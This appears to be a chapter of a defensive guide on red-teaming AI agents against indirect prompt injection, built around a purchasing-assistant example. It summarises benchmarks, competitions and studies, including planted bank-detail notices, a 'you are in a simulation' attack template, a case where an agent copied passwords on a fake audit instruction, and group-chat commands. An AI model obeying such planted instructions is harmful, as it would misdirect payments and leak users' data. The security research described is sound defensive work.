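A team that builds a tree from memory will miss attacks, and published lists can fill some of the gaps. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, describes 17 threats to agents, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and supply chain compromise. It also includes a series of questions that help a team identify which threats are relevant to its agent. For instance, if the agent relies on stored memory, the team should consider memory poisoning.

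One of OWASP's examples resembles the payment tree. An attacker uses planted text to make an AI office assistant replace a vendor's bank details, and the user trusts the answer and makes the transfer. OWASP classes this as human manipulation because a person takes the last step. The payment tree stops before that step. To cover it, the red team could add a root, "the money leaves the firm", as an AND node whose two children are the existing tree and "someone on the finance team releases the payment".

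OWASP also has a shorter list of ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they claim that the risks are not theoretical and name an example for six of them. One of these examples, EchoLeak, was a researchers' demonstration, so the list is better evidence of what can happen than of what attackers have done. OWASP ranks another set of ten agent risks by how severe experts judge them to be, with tool misuse near the top. That ranking is for agents in general, and a firm whose agent can make payments may need a different order.

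ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems more broadly, and OWASP refers readers to it for threats that aren't specific to agents. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. A red team building an attack tree can use the stages to check that an AND node has all its steps, and the techniques to suggest leaves. Chu objects that lists organized by attack type leave out time, so they don't distinguish an attack that works at once from one that stays dormant in an agent's memory for weeks. The survey therefore maps OWASP's and ATLAS's categories onto the layers of an agent.

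Microsoft's list has more testing behind it. The company's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in April 2025, based largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* presents the version of June 2026, which draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents. It adds seven categories:

- Supply chain compromise: a third-party component, such as a plugin or a prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behavior.
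- Goal hijacking: planted instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's aim.
- Trust escalation between agents: one agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and another believes it.
- Visual attacks: an agent that operates a screen reads instructions in images or page elements that seem harmless to people.
- Session contamination: information introduced early in a session biases later steps.
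- Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools: for example, a tool's description contains hostile instructions.
- Disclosure of capabilities or design: the agent reveals its tools, memory or approval rules.

The red teamers got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, so the firm should not assume that the finance team will catch every false payment. Planting content from outside was the most reliable way in. The red teamers often combined it with memory poisoning, which could affect later sessions after a single success. Many of the most serious attacks were possible because agents revealed how they worked.

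Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "very high" rather than counts, so a red team can't turn them into probabilities for its tree. But they come from attacks on working products, so they still help set priorities. Microsoft recommends starting with an inventory of each agent's plugins, tool servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. A red team that starts from failures therefore still needs part of the list of what the agent reads.

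### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short threat models from 2025 connect what an agent reads to what it can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. It advises that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

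| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A: untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail, invitations, web pages and portal text |
| Private data | B: sensitive systems or private data | Can reach the mailbox, contracts and payment queue |
| External communication | C: changing state or communicating externally | Sends mail and prepares payments |

The assistant has the whole trifecta, so a planted email could make it send contract prices to a stranger. But the trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). If the firm removed every way for the assistant to send data out, the trifecta would no longer apply, but a false notice in the mailbox could still redirect a payment.

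The Rule of Two covers that case because preparing a payment changes state. The assistant has all three properties, which means it needs supervision. The finance team checks its payments, but nobody checks its emails, so it breaks the rule. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read only trusted sources, or limit C by having a person approve its emails as well. Without B, the assistant couldn't do its job. The Frontier Model Forum supports such limits but notes that they can make agents less useful.

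Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to its diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers most of the objection, but it means a firm can't apply the rule until it has decided which of its systems are sensitive.

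Neither model helps a red team choose between channels. The assistant's mailbox already gives it untrusted input, so adding web search doesn't change the result of either model.

### Choosing tests from goals and channels

An attack tree can contain only goals and attacks that someone has thought of. Schneier admits that its builders may forget an attack, and suggests passing the tree to other people, over several months if necessary. Hernan and colleagues tell developers to assume that someone wants their data, even if the developers can't imagine why.

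The AI company Perplexity's response to a US government inquiry, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mentions a goal that the payment tree misses. An attacker could make an agent buy from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. The payment would go to the account the firm intended, and no data would leak. A red team with only the payment tree would have no reason to look for this. If it went through the list of channels, it would come to web search results and could ask what the writer of a product review might want.

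The list also shows that the tree has no branch for calendar invitations. An attacker could put the false notice in an invitation for the same cost as in mail, $100 + $10 + $400 = $510. With this branch added, the cheapest attack still costs $510 even if the firm checks mail senders, rather than rising to $900, so the check gains the firm nothing against this attacker.

A count of openings would have included the calendar, but the team would not have learned from it to watch for a wrong account number. Even the damage values that Manadhata and Wing add to the count depend on someone first thinking of that harm.

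A red team can combine the two approaches in a grid, with a row for each channel and a column for each harmful result. The assistant's eight channels and three results (a payment to the wrong account, a leaked contract and a worse purchase) give 24 possible tests. The team can use the trees to decide which to run first, starting with the easiest paths to the most harmful results. If a channel appears in none of the trees, the team should still test it at least once and check everything the assistant does afterwards, because an attacker may have thought of a use for it that the team has not.

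## Testing the model with adaptive attacks, and whether the channel matters

The purchasing assistant could pass all 24 tests in the red team's grid just because the attacks were weak, and the firm might take this as evidence that the assistant is safe. Researchers who start from the model's weaknesses would therefore rather spend the time on a few very good attacks than on listing more places to put poor ones.

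The same model processes the text from every channel, so an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can put that wording in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. Closing one channel does little against such an attacker, but making the model resistant to the wording protects all eight. If skilled attackers can get past the model through any channel, a red team should first find out how much skill that takes.

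To test the model, the team needs adaptive attacks, which it revises based on how the target and its defenses respond. Ye and colleagues suggested that models have memorized known attacks in training, which would make those attacks a poor substitute.

### From known attacks to new ones

Early tests of agents mostly used fixed attacks. The best-known example is AgentDojo, a test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel booking service and the chat service Slack. Each of its more than 900 tests pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task from the attacker. As Hofer and colleagues explain, the attacker's text goes into a placeholder in realistic content, such as the body of an email. A program then checks whether the agent took the action, such as sending an email or moving money.

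AgentDojo's original results are dated, but other researchers have kept building on the framework. In January 2025, CAISI used it to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest known attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases. The American and British red teamers then developed new attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases. The agent and its channels were the same in both tests, so a team that tried only the known attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

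The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red teamers had developed them only for the workspace. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the agent's surroundings. This supports testing the model first.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent for a single attempt and 80 percent over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, all 25 would fail in fewer than one case in a billion. They all failed in about a fifth of cases, so the agent resisted some attacks reliably and others only by luck. Success also depended on the task. Attackers often got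 the agent to download and run a harmful script, but seldom got it to carry out the theft and ransom.

Hofer and colleagues later automated the search for new attacks in AgentDojo. One language model wrote an attack, received the target's response and a score, and tried again. When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, those meant to work across many tasks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7 percent of the time against GPT-5 itself. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, the rate against GPT-5 was 0.4 percent, which a tester with a weak attacker could easily have mistaken for safety. Even the 4.7 percent can mislead, because it is an average over many attempts. In 30 percent of the task pairs, at least one of four separately developed attacks worked.

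These automated attacks did not carry over as well as CAISI's. Against GPT-5 they failed completely in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had left out when developing them. The crudest attack, which just states the malicious task, worked against Qwen3-4B about 25 percent of the time in Slack and 20 percent in the bank, but almost never in the workspace or the travel service. The settings differ in their tasks and tools as well as their channels, so we can't tell from these figures which of these caused the variation.

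### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger test with skilled attackers, a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as online shopping or healthcare in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in 8. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a particular harmful action and keep the agent's final answer from revealing it.

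Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent, and beat every model at least once. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, they beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. A firm choosing between these two models could therefore have changed its risk a great deal while keeping the same channels.

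Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8 percent), then screen use (3.1 percent) and coding (2.5 percent). This order did not hold for every model. Gemini was most vulnerable in screen use, where 16.2 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9 percent in tool use. Opus was also more vulnerable in screen use (1.1 percent) than in tool use (0.6 percent). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training.

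The low percentages are easy to misread because they count every attempt, including beginners' first drafts. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13 percent of those submissions succeeded. A thief needs only one successful attack and may be able to reuse it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again.

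Successful attacks often worked on other models too, but mostly on models weaker than the one they had first beaten. The researchers reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same pattern. A red team could therefore develop its attacks against the most resistant model it can get and then try them on the firm's own agent.

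The best evidence for starting with the model is a single attack template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and presents the attacker's text as the control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The scenarios placed the attacker's text in locations as different as product reviews, configuration files and the sidebars of web pages. One participant wrote all 63 of the attacks that used the template, without any study of channels.

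Other results from the competition suggest the opposite. The researchers ranked 27 attack strategies by success in tool use, coding and screen use, and only one strategy ranked in the top three in more than one setting.

### The text is already in place

In AgentDojo, the CAISI experiments and the competition, the attacker's text is already where the agent will read it. The competition's organizers wrote each conversation up to the point where the agent had fetched outside content, and left one marked gap for the attack. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text. That is fair given how much the attackers knew, but successes kept rising roughly in step with attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

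For the false bank notice, this assumption leaves out the three days from Monday to Thursday. Whether the assistant retrieves the notice at all is a separate question. The assumption also means nobody has to ask who could have put the text there. A success rate for planted calendar invitations doesn't help a firm that doesn't know its assistant reads invitations.

Someone who favors starting with the model could accept all this and still say a rough list is enough. If text is about equally dangerous in every channel once the agent has read it, the team can make a quick list, test the easiest channel and apply the result to the rest. But if the channel changes how likely the model is to follow instructions in the text, the team has to test each one.

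### INFUSE: planted in one place, read in another

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test built partly to learn which channels attacks get in through. The agent works on an isolated computer and has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing documentation. The researchers wrote 56 attacks by hand, covering data theft, unauthorized changes to data, gaining extra privileges, damaging the system and installing hostile software.

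The design separates where an attacker plants text from how the agent reads it. It covers five places to plant text (file names, file contents, configuration files, command output and archives) and twelve ways to read it, including opening a file, looking at a log and receiving an error message. Text planted in one place can reach the agent in more than one way. For instance, an agent may never open a file but run a command that prints part of it. The purchasing assistant can likewise read a false account number in an email on Thursday and in its own notes a month later.

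In one run, the user asked an agent to remove weak encryption from a program. The output of its first command contained text from the attackers, who claimed that a security audit required checking the stored passwords for a cloud account. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, treated this as part of its task. It read the passwords, copied them into one of the project's files and went back to the encryption.

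Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defenses, attacks succeeded an average of 19.6 percent of the time as judged by a language model, and 15.4 percent as judged by a program that looked for concrete traces of the attack. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because its runs often hit a spending limit and may have ended before the agent could carry out the attacker's task. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that result as robustness.

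The researchers ran all these tests in one simple harness, which lets the model issue one command at a time. To see how much the harness mattered, they took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 (22.4 percent) succeeded again. The share ranged from 9.3 percent for GPT-5-Nano in Codex to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code. Some of the drop is probably chance, because the researchers picked combinations that had already succeeded once, and such attacks often fail on a second try even in the same harness. Still, a success rate from one harness is a poor guide to the rate in another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test the model without the rest of the system.

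INFUSE records the channel of everything the agent reads, so it could in principle show which channels are most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues report success rates by model, task and type of harm, but not by channel.

Even if they had, the design would make such rates hard to interpret. The researchers ran each attack only on tasks that offered a suitable place to plant it, so the tasks and attacks varied from channel to channel. Success rates ranged from 4.6 percent for an image-processing task to 51.6 percent for a technical writing task, so a channel that appeared mostly in writing tasks would look dangerous even if the channel itself had little effect. The agent also had to come across the planted text by itself, so a failed attack could mean that the agent either ignored the text or never read it.

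### LivePI: success rates by channel

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) does give rates by channel. The researchers tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and gave it working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker had five goals: to find and send out wallet files, turn off the firewall, run an unknown program, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers tried 169 attacks on each of five models.

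| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

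The most striking result came from group chats, where a stranger in a WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group simply told the agent what to do. This worked every time on every model. Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code and found that it gave every group member's messages the same role label as the owner's, while it labeled emails, documents and web pages as tool results. The default settings also let anyone in the group give the agent instructions.

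The group chat attacks needed no clever wording, and a more resistant model didn't help. Opus 4.6 had the fewest successful attacks, 18 out of 169, but 15 of those came through group chat. Without that channel, its rate would have been about 2 percent. Someone who tested only the model, using the best available attacks and delivering each as a tool result, would have missed the agent's worst flaw. Someone who listed the channels and checked how the harness labels each one could have found it without running any attacks.

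The repository result doesn't belong in the same comparison because the model didn't have to obey any planted text. In those four cases, the attacker hid harmful code in a software package, and the code ran when the agent installed or loaded it. The researchers also point out that four cases are too few for a reliable rate.

Email, the local document and the online tutorial make a better comparison, because Zhao and colleagues tested all three with the same ten attack wordings and the same five goals. Across the five models, 25 percent of attacks succeeded through the document, 9 percent through email and 4 percent through the tutorial. The differences can be less certain for a single model. For example, 17 of 50 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex through the document and 10 of 50 through email, a gap that could be chance. The counts for GLM-5 were 25 and 3, a gap that is very unlikely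 to be chance.

But the user's request also changed with the channel. For email, the user asked the agent to check the five latest messages and reply. For the tutorial, the user wanted to learn a programming language and asked the agent to follow the setup steps. For the document, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list in order, and the attacker's text was one of the items. An agent told to carry out a list has a good reason to carry out everything on it, so the higher rate for documents may be mostly due to the request rather than the channel. If the user had asked for a summary of the list, the three channels might have ranked differently.

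Zhao and colleagues also tested a defense that screens incoming text and checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded through any channel, and the defense interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. They had written some of its rules with these attacks in mind, so it may do worse against others. Still, the result suggests that a firm can protect several channels at once by controlling what the agent does.

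### Holding the wording constant

Other tests have the opposite problem to LivePI's because they change the wording along with the channel. *ClawSafety* (2026) refined its attacks separately for email, web pages and skills, which are files of instructions that an agent uses for a kind of task. A real attacker would do the same, but if email attacks then succeed more often than web attacks, the reason could be the channel or better wording in the email attacks.

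Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, avoided this by testing every combination of 16 channels, 35 attacker goals, 13 forms of wording and two delivery methods, so every channel got the same mixture of goals and wordings. The delivery methods were plain text and a real file from which software extracted the text. This made 16 × 35 × 13 × 2 = 14,560 runs, all on one harness with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

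Attacks succeeded 5.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied by channel. Attacks in skills succeeded 14.3 percent of the time as text and 16.0 percent as files, while those in code comments succeeded 3.5 percent of the time both ways. The rate for chat messages was 9.5 percent as text but 1.3 percent as files, and the rate for calendar events was 7.7 percent as text and 4.2 percent as files. Text in characters invisible to people never worked when the researchers supplied it directly, but worked 25.5 percent of the time in a file. A red team that pastes its attack into a chat window could therefore get the wrong answer for a channel, so it should send a real invitation or document instead.

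The attacker's goal mattered even more, so channels can be compared only when they are tested with the same goals. Three of the 35 goals required only a certain phrase in the agent's answer, and a language model judged 35.7 percent of those attacks successful. For the 32 goals that required an action, such as sending mail, the figure was 2.5 percent.

The experiment still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the channel. The agent received emails, documents and skills through different tools, and skills also differ in purpose. An agent loads a skill to follow it, so it is unsurprising that the model followed attacks in skills more often.

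Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, came closest to a clean comparison. They designed 30 long tasks in which an agent has to read many sources. Within each task, they moved the same attack from one source to another while keeping the user's request and the harness the same. They used 36 kinds of source, from files in a software project to messages and calendars, and tried the beginning, middle and end of each. They also tried to ensure that the agent would read the planted text. For the programming tasks, they first ran the agent three times without an attack, then planted attacks only in files it had opened every time.

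An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's README or to-do file as when they were in its code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this a trust region effect, meaning that the agent seems to trust some parts of its surroundings more than others. The pattern differed between agents, so a ranking of channels for one agent may be wrong for another. When attacks failed, the agents usually ignored them without openly rejecting them.

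This is good evidence that the channel matters even after the agent has read the text. It applies less directly to the purchasing assistant, because the 2.6 figure comes from comparing files within a software project. The assistant's mailbox and web search differ from each other in more ways than those files do, including who can write to them and why the assistant usually reads them. The researchers also admit they couldn't guarantee the agent read the text in every run.

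### A fair comparison of channels

A red team could run a similar experiment on the purchasing assistant, using four channels that it can read in a single task.

1. The team chooses one request that makes the assistant read incoming mail, the calendar, the shared drive and the supplier portal. An office manager might ask it to check the next paper delivery against the contract and prepare payment of the latest invoice.
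2. The team writes several versions of a notice that the supplier's bank account has changed, giving an account that belongs to the firm.
3. For each run, it picks a version and a channel at random and puts the notice there. The other three channels get a harmless notice of the same length.
4. The model, the harness, the tools and the rest of the content stay the same, and the team resets the assistant's memory after every run.
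5. The team checks the log to see whether the notice reached the model's input, and then whether the assistant prepared a payment to the account in the notice.

Because the team assigns channels at random, any other influence, such as an update to the model halfway through, should affect all four channels about equally. The team needs about 200 runs per channel, compared with LivePI's 50, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 20 percent.

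If the assistant always checks its mail first and the portal last, a difference between them could come from the timing. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) shows how to test timing separately, by keeping the same 20 scenarios and changing only the step at which the attack arrives. The team could also change the order in which the request mentions the four sources. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, can handle much of the preparation. It keeps the wording of an attack separate from the email, web page or calendar file that carries it, so a tester can combine any wording with any channel.

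Where the harness gives channels different labels, the team should vary those too. Zhao and colleagues read the code and identified the label as a main cause of the group chat failures. They could have confirmed this by sending the same messages with the label for tool results. If the success rate had dropped, the firm would know that it could keep the channel and change the label. INFUSE has a related result on a set of especially vulnerable tasks, where 58.2 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense. Marking each piece of outside text with its source and reminding the model not to obey that text lowered the rate by 32.5 percentage points.

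No text suits every channel equally well, which limits what a test with identical text can show. A notice about a bank account looks normal in an email but odd in a calendar invitation, so the calendar may seem safer than it would be against an attacker who wrote for it. The team can then run a second round, spending equal time developing the best attack it can for each channel. The first round shows how much the channel changes the effect of a given text, and the second shows how well an attacker could do in each channel with some effort.

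The second round is the kind of adaptive testing that CAISI and the competition used, repeated for each channel. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this repetition is worthwhile. In their tests, an automated attacker trained to choose both where to place an attack and how to word it succeeded more often than one that improved only the wording. Advanced models acting as red teamers also couldn't reliably pick the best place in advance. A team that wants stronger attacks therefore needs a list of places to try them.

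## Can the list of what an agent reads be complete?

A red team can only test the places on its list, and the purchasing assistant's eight channels so far are based on a general idea of what such an agent reads, which leaves gaps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reviews 470 published notices of flaws in OpenClaw, the personal agent that failed the group chat tests. Four of the notices describe text that reached the model from places few people would check for an attack: the details of a Slack channel, the headers of a log, the name of a link and the path of a file. OpenClaw's harness added this text to the input as background information, although an attacker could word it as an instruction.

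A team can find most of an agent's inputs in three passes. It reads the agent's configuration, records everything the harness sends to the model during ordinary work, and traces each recorded passage back to its source. These passes can make the list nearly complete, but they can't prove that nothing is missing.

### Reading the configuration

The team begins with four parts of the configuration:

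- connectors, which link the agent to services such as a mailbox or a shared drive
- tool descriptions
- instruction files, which the harness adds to the input as standing orders
- retrieval stores, the collections of documents that the harness can search

For each one, the team lists everything the harness can read, including what it seldom reads. For example, the purchasing assistant's drive connector may cover every folder on the drive, though the assistant normally needs only the contracts and price lists. Recording could miss the other folders for months.

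Published checklists help make the list more complete. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, names tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills and messages from other agents. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including one for the wider ecosystem of outside components, which a team could forget if it looks only at its own software.

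But checklists for older software have left out a lot. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli studied 1,444 vulnerability reports and descriptions of common weaknesses and found 254 components of attack surfaces that were missing from the research literature. On average, earlier work had covered only 6.7 percent of the components they identified in program code. Their count includes attackers' targets and methods as well as entry points, so it doesn't measure what share of an agent's inputs a checklist would miss.

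Configuration review also can't show text that doesn't exist yet. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of agents that use tools offered by websites, distinguishes attacks in a tool's description from attacks in the content it returns. The description exists when someone registers the tool, but the returned content exists only after the agent calls it. Labels that the harness attached at registration gave almost no protection against either attack. A team that approves the supplier portal's connector likewise learns little about the messages that will come through it.

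### Recording what the model receives

The team can place a gateway between the harness and the model to see what the model actually receives. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) describes such a setup as part of a testing method called GDA Measurement.

1. The harness assembles its input as usual but sends it to the gateway.
2. The gateway converts the request to the format that the chosen model expects and passes it on.
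3. It sends a copy of the full request and the model's full answer to a separate capture program.
4. The capture program adds the time and the name of the model, then stores the text word for word. The tester can later pick out a single run by its time and model.

Neither the agent nor the attacker controls this record. Text has to pass through the gateway to reach the model, so the agent can't hide anything the model reads from the gateway. In Han's tests, the attacker could only send the agent messages and had no access to the gateway or the stored copies. A firm has to preserve that separation. If the agent can edit files on the machine that holds the record, an attacker who steers the agent could change the record too.

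The stored text includes the labels and wrapping that the harness adds, which can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Han tested three harnesses with the same five models, using attacks sent as messages from another agent. Attacks succeeded in 12 percent of runs with Hermes, 24 percent with OpenClaw and 45 percent with Claude Code. The recordings suggested that differences in labeling explained these results. Hermes marked each message as untrusted and added a warning not to follow instructions in it, OpenClaw only noted where the message had come from, and Claude Code added nothing.

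Han then took the attack and model for which the harnesses had differed most, and replaced the Hermes warning with a neutral one. The attack had never succeeded on that model with the original warning, but it succeeded in 12 of 20 runs with the neutral one. A list with only the entry "messages from other agents" would have left out this difference.

Recording can also miss some of what an agent reads. Han notes that the gateway can't directly observe anything the agent does without calling the model. The tester has to infer such actions from the surrounding requests and the state of the machine afterwards. If the harness uses a second model to summarize documents, the team has to route that model's traffic through the gateway too. If the model's provider runs a web search on its own servers, the pages may not appear in the request that the gateway copies.

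The recordings are also long, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The team can compare each request with the one before it and read only what is new. This is the best place to look for inputs that people tend to forget:

- **File names.** The assistant lists a folder on the shared drive and reads every file name, even if it opens none of the files.
- **Error messages.** The supplier portal rejects an order and returns an explanation.
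- **Logs.** The assistant looks up why a delivery notice failed to arrive and reads the mail server's log, which includes subject lines from outside mail.
- **Text in images.** A supplier sends a scanned invoice, and either the model reads the image or other software extracts the words.
- **Messages from other agents.** A supplier's sales agent answers a question about stock.

Nguyen and colleagues also count files that the agent itself produced.

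### Tracing passages to their sources

A recording shows that a passage reached the model, and usually which tool returned it, but the passage may have come from somewhere else originally. For example, a price list on the shared drive may be an attachment that an employee saved from a supplier's email. In that case, the team should list email as the source and the drive as a place the passage went through.

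Text that the agent wrote is harder to trace. Suppose a recording from June contains a note with a supplier's account number, written by the assistant. The team finds the task in which the assistant saved the note and looks at everything in the model's input at that moment. It finds two emails, a contract and a web page. If one of those was a summary the agent wrote, the team traces the summary in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches text from outside the agent.

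Searching for the exact words of planted text won't always work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an agent, warns that such text can still have an effect after the agent has reworded it. The team also can't rely on the sources that the agent cites in its notes, because they may cover only part of the history behind a note, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out. That paper's auditing method therefore checks each note twice, once against the cited passages and once against a wider stretch of the earlier conversation.

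The summaries that a harness makes when a conversation gets too long need the same treatment. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), such summaries affect every long session, including those of agents with no memory feature. A memory system can leave out a doubtful passage, but the summarizer has to process the whole conversation, and its summary no longer shows which parts came from outside.

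When the team can't tell which source a note came from, the cautious choice is to list every possible source. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, has a similar rule. It records the origins of each piece of memory and gives anything derived from several pieces the lowest authority among them. Listing every possible source will sometimes put suspicion on a harmless one. In the account number example, the team would list the web page even if the assistant had copied the number from the contract.

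Tracing is much easier if the harness records origins from the start. The memory system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) labels each memory, when it is saved, with the channel it arrived on. The system can assign this label without judging whether the content is true. OpenClaw's developers added something similar after they found that their harness stored a message from another agent as if the user had typed it. The OpenClaw analysis proposes going further and tagging every piece of text that enters the input with its origin. A team could then look up most sources instead of reconstructing them.

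### The assistant's inventory

Each row of the inventory needs six fields. The source and route fields record where the text comes from and how it gets into the input, including the label the harness gives it. The team uses the format to decide what kind of test content to make. The frequency shows how long a test may have to wait. The persistence field records whether the text stays where the assistant can read it again in a later task. The last field lists the tools available when the model reads the text, since these limit the harm that can result.

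The route should also include the text's position in the input. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tested stored files that three harnesses loaded automatically. Models followed planted text more often when it was in the user's message, loaded during a task, than when it was in the system message, loaded at the start.

The table below fills in the fields for the purchasing assistant, with invented frequencies from a recording of 400 tasks over two weeks.

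| Source | Route and label | Format | Tasks (of 400) | Where it persists | Tools available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | Chat window; user message | Text, pasted text, attached files | 400 | In the conversation | All |
| Incoming mail | Mail search; tool result | Text, web formatting, PDFs, scans | 260 | In the mailbox | All |
| Calendar invitations | Calendar search; tool result | Titles, descriptions, notes | 30 | In the calendar | All |
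| Shared drive | Document search; tool result | Documents, spreadsheets, file names | 180 | On the drive | All |
| Web search results | Search tool; tool result | Extracts, full pages, images | 90 | On the website | All |
| Supplier portal | Portal connector; tool result | Catalogue text, messages, errors | 120 | On the portal | All |
| Tool descriptions | Loaded by the harness; tool list | Text | 400 | With the tool's provider | All |
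| Its own memory | Loaded by the harness; saved note | Text in the assistant's words | 210 | In the memory store | All |

The last column is the same in every row because every tool is available at every step in this harness. If the firm later hides the payment tool during web searches, the team should update the web row and check which saved notes contain web text.

The frequencies also show how long the team has to record. If the assistant reads a source in a share f of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that n recorded tasks all miss the source is:

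chance of missing it = (1 − f)ⁿ

The assistant reads calendar invitations in 7.5 percent of tasks, so a recording of 20 tasks would miss them about one time in five. For a source that it reads in 1 percent of tasks, the team needs to record about 300 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that tasks are independent, but real tasks aren't. If the firm renews its contracts in December, a two-week recording in June won't include the renewals, however many tasks it covers.

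### Evidence from crash reports

The best evidence that observation can approximate an attack surface comes from a study of Windows 8, *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*. When a program crashes, the system can save a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues reasoned that if users' activity can crash a piece of code, outside data can probably reach it. They collected these traces, left out crashes caused by hardware, and counted all the Windows code that appeared in the rest as part of the attack surface. This also picked up indirect entry points without anyone having to follow data through the program by hand.

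The crashes covered 48.4 percent of the binaries (compiled program files) in Windows 8, and those binaries contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities.

| Source of traces | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in ordinary applications | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| Crashes in the core of Windows | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Crashes that testers caused with malformed data | 0.9% | 14.9% |
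| Applications and core combined | 48.4% | 94.6% |

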